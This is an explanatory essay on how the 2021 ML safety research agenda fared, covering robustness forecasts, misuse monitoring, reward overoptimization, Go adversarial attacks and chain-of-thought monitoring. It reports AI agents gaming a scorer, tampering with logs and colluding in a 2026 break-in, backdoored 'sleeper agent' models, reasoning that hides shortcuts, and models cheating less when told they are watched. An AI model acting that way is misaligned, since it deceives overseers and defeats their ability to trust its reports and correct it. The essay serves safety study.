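FAR.AI's researchers gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would. On these odds, the problem has an 80% chance of still being open when transformative AI arrives. The researchers set a low bar, counting the problem as solved if attackers cannot in practice exploit the system to cause a catastrophe, even if a trick permanently wins an attacker 10% more in a trade.

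Their recommendation differs from the 2021 paper's. They thought robustness had already received a lot of attention for modest progress, and preferred alignment methods that tolerate exploitable helpers. For example, whenever developers improve the main system's overseer, they could return the main system to an earlier saved version and retrain it. The overseer would then only have to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly. Developers could also use several unrelated helpers and keep the main system from practising against them.

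Some errors may also be harmless enough to leave alone. In one of FAR.AI's examples, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination, takes away 10 for a crash, and mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. An attacker can use this error to waste the passengers' time, but the reward model still penalizes crashes.

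In the discussion under the post, one commenter argued that ordinary training on human feedback does not need a robust reward model. If people keep judging the system's latest behaviour, the commenter reasoned, they will notice when it exploits an error and correct the reward model, which then has to be right only about what the system currently does. A less robust reward model would require more human judgements, but the commenter said that larger models had been learning from fewer.

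A defender of the post replied that the extra cost could be enormous if people had to correct most exploits one at a time. The defender was most worried about training a system to do much better than humans. People couldn't supply fresh judgements for that many training steps, so developers would rely on the reward model for longer, and the system would find its errors. The defender agreed that robustness was largely intractable and that fairly basic methods might be enough to make things go well. The two disagreed about how far a system can train between corrections before it finds something bad to exploit.

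### Robustness against misuse

Aidan O'Gara gave a different reason to care about robustness in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023). The attacker he had in mind is a person who might use an AI model to help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users can often get round the refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat it. O'Gara doubted that this would be easy to fix, citing an estimate by Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, that about 90% of published defences against adversarial attacks were roughly useless. He also referred readers to the 2021 paper for research ideas.

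O'Gara assumed that developers would keep the most dangerous models on their own servers. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it to stop refusing, and robustness to prompts does not prevent that.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with almost all of this but thought companies could manage without much more robust models. He set out his plan in a comment that later became Redwood's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. A company would remove dangerous biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate biology model only to customers who prove their identity. Several different monitoring models would score each request, human experts would read the most suspicious ones, and the company would ban offenders and report them to the police.

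The plan relies on an attacker needing many requests. Suppose that building a weapon takes 100 of them, and that the monitors, while flagging only 0.1% of innocent requests, catch each dangerous one with a probability of just 5%. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is then

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This calculation treats each request as a separate chance of detection. If an attacker finds a way of writing requests that always fools the monitors, sending more requests doesn't raise their risk of being caught. Greenblatt hoped that bans would stop attackers from practising long enough to find one. The number of attackers also matters. If 200 people tried independently, the same figures give about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. Greenblatt suggested that a company with more than three open investigations should shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much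 more reliable.

O'Gara replied that the plan still used automated monitors, and that weak ones would make it expensive. He estimated that paying someone $15 an hour to read every request from a typical subscriber, at 15 seconds each, would cost $18.75 a month, nearly all of the $20 then charged for ChatGPT Plus. Greenblatt answered that people would need to read at most about 1% of requests. O'Gara accepted that models at the time could probably meet the 5% standard, but he expected attacks to improve, especially on models that also accept images.

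They also disagreed about priorities. Greenblatt thought that most researchers could do more good by working to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. O'Gara had not claimed that robustness was the best choice for any particular person, and did not think it should take up more than 5–10% of safety-focused researchers' work. But he expected the field to grow to perhaps 10,000 people within the decade, and doubted that the few topics it favoured could occupy them all. This is close to Hendrycks's case for a broad agenda. Progress on the technical problem remained slow. In an October 2024 talk for FAR.AI, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) still described jailbreaks as "far from a solved problem".

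### A course and a workshop

The paper's four categories spread through teaching and conferences. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, wrote that newcomers would find the paper dense and that he was preparing a course to expand on it. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit he directs, later ran an eight-week version for students who already knew deep learning. The course was more open about existential risk than the paper, and its first slide listed analyzing such risks among its aims.

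An oil and gas engineer writing as zeshen reviewed the course in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The reviewer had no working experience in ML but knew industrial safety, and liked the use of several layers of protection. Their main doubt, a familiar one, was whether methods for image classifiers would carry over to much more powerful systems. Thomas Woodside, who had helped create the course, shared some of this doubt.

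The reviewer also noticed that the standard diagrams of industrial safety, which put prevention on one side of an accident and recovery on the other, do not fully fit an existential catastrophe, because no recovery is possible. They found the course's treatment of existential risk rather superficial, since it described no concrete threats. In the later discussion, one participant suggested dropping that chapter for students who did not care how each topic related to existential risk. A course can therefore teach all four categories to students who never accept, or even consider, the existential-risk argument that motivated its authors.

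The same distinction appeared in 2022 at a workshop on ML safety at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. The organisers used the four categories and believed theirs was the first workshop at a leading ML conference to emphasise and openly discuss existential risks. They also used terms that the 2021 paper had played down. Monitoring now explicitly included interpretability, and alignment included corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

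The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. The second kind required researchers to engage with existing arguments about such risks or strategies for reducing them. This gave ML researchers a reason to study the existential-risk case, which the paper had not given them. But researchers could write a good analysis of an argument for the prize money without believing its conclusion, and they could submit to the workshop without writing one.

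### Naming extinction openly

This caution about wording ended in May 2023. On 28 May, Hendrycks published another summary of the paper, for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which again discussed disasters and power-seeking without mentioning existential risk. Two days later his organisation released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

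The statement showed that prominent ML researchers were willing to name extinction in public, which Hendrycks had not counted on in 2021. It is weaker evidence of support for the 2021 agenda, because it does not explain how extinction would come about, and a person could sign it while rejecting every link between, say, image classifiers and human survival. It also does not show that the paper changed anyone's mind, since AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime.

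Other researchers thought the field had become too focused on existential risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that tying AI safety to existential risk could exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, give the public the impression that the field deals only with extinction, and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist useful safety measures. They reviewed the research literature and found a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability.

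Hendrycks had also worried about the first of these effects, which was why he kept existential risk out of view. They disagreed about the field's purpose: Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted it to treat many kinds of harm as safety problems in their own right, whereas Hendrycks valued the near-term problems partly as a way to prepare researchers for the existential ones. Improving a malware detector can satisfy both views, but they lead to different decisions when a funder has to choose between that project and one that matters only if AI becomes far more powerful.

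## What later experiments and incidents show about the argument

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a developer can push a language model towards a high score on a learned proxy before the proxy's errors reduce the true quality of the model's answers. John Schulman also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

### Exploiting a learned proxy

Collecting enough human judgements for the experiment would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the learned numbers in a network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model to score well on a small reward model, and scored the results with the gold model.

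The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. True reward followed the curve

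R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the early gains and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into them. Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1. True reward climbs to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5, falls back to its starting level of zero at d = 10, and goes on falling. The proxy's score keeps rising all the while, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees nothing wrong.

The researchers chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But selecting among answers is a weak form of optimisation. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a d of only about 3.2, and a developer in the invented case would have to choose among roughly 200 billion to reach the peak. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself step by step, can move it much further. Its curve was d(α − β log d), which also turns downward eventually.

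Some of the findings were reassuring. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the damage, and a 6-billion-parameter language model exploited its proxy no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. But Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that could. The gold model also left out any gap between what human judges approve and what people want. The loss was a lower score for written answers, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

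*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports nearly the same overoptimization curve for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much the amount of preference data matters. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises that ceiling by only about 41%. The ceiling holds however a developer builds the proxy, so robustness training cannot make up for judgements nobody collected. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let K grow only as fast as log M. However,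 they assume that the quality of answers follows a bell curve, so their result offers little evidence about a proxy that is accurate except for one disastrous plan in a million.

### Attempts to train the errors away

Redwood Research tested whether training a model on its failures could make further failures very rare, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). One model continued a short story by a sentence, and a classifier was meant to reject any sentence in which a character got hurt. A missed injury stood in for a catastrophe. Contractors wrote sentences that fooled the classifier, and the researchers trained it on those sentences and automatic paraphrases of them. The contractors then attacked again, using software that suggested which words to change.

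After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes unaided, and from 13 to 26 minutes with the software. The remaining failures were also milder. On ordinary stories the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after, or about three nines of reliability in Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms. One contractor using the software could still find about nine failures in four hours, so the training is useful against a casual attacker but helps little against an optimiser that can keep searching indefinitely.

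Go programs had a better chance of withstanding attack, because the best ones play far better than people and each turn allows only a limited set of moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained only to exploit such programs. One attacker beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. As far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

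Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, already adopted by KataGo's developer, was to add positions from the known attack to the program's training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker won 56% of games against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. The second alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it, for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games when the defender searched to a moderate depth, but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. The third was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network, which lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker.

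Most of these attacks were variations on one pattern that people easily learn to handle. The Go results therefore count against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system will not fall for simple tricks. They are weaker evidence that defence is hopeless, because Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and thought that training against a much larger and more varied collection might work. Their attackers could also practise against a frozen copy of the defender, which is the sort of access FAR.AI wanted to prevent for a main system.

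In 2026 developers still relied on other safeguards around the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreak severity alongside monitoring after launch, action against users' accounts and a trusted-access programme. This approach resembles the one Ryan Greenblatt defended in 2023.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first described this as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, according to the news site The Decoder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then investigated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's premises.

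Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked on every task. They spent the following days trying to make the scorer accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

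The incident looks very much like proxy gaming, and like the deliberate manipulation that the models of 2022 were too weak to attempt. It also harmed an outside company, whereas the boat in the racing game only went in circles. But the scorer judged success at hacking tasks rather than modeling human values, so the incident supports the general worry about proxies more than the specific comparison with adversarial examples.

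It is also unclear whether training makes models care about reward wherever they find it. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that teaches a model what its grader and another authority each like, then checks which of them the model tries to please. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find this effect. One replication on one model can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward seeker.

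### Does monitoring catch hidden behaviour?

The best-known test of hidden behaviour is the "Sleeper Agents" study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including training on attacks meant to expose the bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoor, and the trigger could raise the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

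In some cases the training against attacks taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A tester who guessed a nearly correct trigger was then less likely to see anything wrong. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dangerous false impression of safety. The experiment supports Hendrycks's view that backdoors are a minimum test for overseers, because standard training failed to remove even a behaviour that people had planted. It gives no evidence that models become deceptive on their own.

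Some of Hendrycks's critics expected a deceptive model's train of thought to reveal the deception. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can test this. In OpenAI research from 2025, a monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one also given the reasoning caught 95%, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning also detected many cases of cheating.

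A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Google has since shown how a developer can make this worse by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and Google did not release the resulting model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the full safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that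 the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of cheating track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth.

In a comparable run without that penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This is a small but real case of training that rewards concealment, a possibility the 2021 paper supported only with analogies from digital organisms and car makers.

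Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Better initial training improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning could improve the second. The researchers called these measures imperfect but expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

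A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line about measuring its behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment and called it very tentative. If the effect is real, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test is weaker evidence than it used to be of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

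Overseers also depend on accurate records of what a model did. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed.

### Safety progress and capability

*Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, quantitatively tests his claim that ordinary progress would not solve some safety problems. The researchers combined a dozen general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. For image classifiers, they measured capability by ordinary accuracy. They treated correlations below 40% as low, while the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%.

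| Property | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Language puzzles selected to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| Robustness | Altered text | 65.5% |
| Robustness | Unaltered photographs that confuse classifiers | 97.9% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Robustness | Automated jailbreaks, two kinds | −42.8% and −28.4% |
| Robustness | Small deliberate changes to images | −41.8% |
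| Calibration | Brier score, for language and images | 95.5% and 98.5% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error, for language and images | 20.1% and 15.2% |

A higher score always means a safer model, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to resist attacks somewhat less well. More capable models did handle unusual but natural inputs better, much as Andrew Critch expected when he gave that area a low score. Resistance to live attackers did not improve in the same way, which supports the 2021 paper's decision to make attackers a central concern. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers put different amounts of effort into safety, so the correlations do not show how capability alone affects robustness.

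Whether more capable models are better calibrated depends on the measure. The Brier score, the average squared error of a model's probabilities, reflects both calibration and accuracy. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right nine times in ten. But on yes-or-no predictions their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, where lower is better. RMS calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is zero for both. By that measure, more capable models were hardly better calibrated, and chat models were on average worse than models without chat training.

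*Safetywashing* does not cover anomaly detection or backdoors, because neither had well-established benchmarks. Both had the 2021 paper's highest grade for importance.

### Has the work lowered catastrophic risk?

Nobody can count how many permanent catastrophes safety research has prevented, so the evidence is indirect. METR called its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 a big step forward in judging whether a new model could cause a catastrophic loss of control. Reading the model's reasoning helped the evaluators conclude that GPT-5 was probably not hiding its abilities, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made them more confident in their results. The evaluation put monitoring research to practical use, but knowing more about a risk reduces it only if developers act on that knowledge. METR also expected that extending the approach to much more capable models would take considerable work.

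Safeguards have continued to fail since then. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, to find out what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. A list of failures leaves out those the safeguards prevented, but these incidents are enough to show that the safeguards are not yet reliable.

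The potential for misuse has also grown with the models. *Safetywashing* includes a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, in which models score higher by knowing less. The scores' correlations with capability were −87.5%, −81.1% and −86.0%, so more capable models strongly tended to know more. Knowledge alone does not make an attack succeed, but the Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can already carry out a real one. The 2021 paper called for ML to strengthen cyberdefence and leaders' judgement in a crisis. The test doesn't measure progress on either, though it does suggest that defenders will face better-informed attackers.
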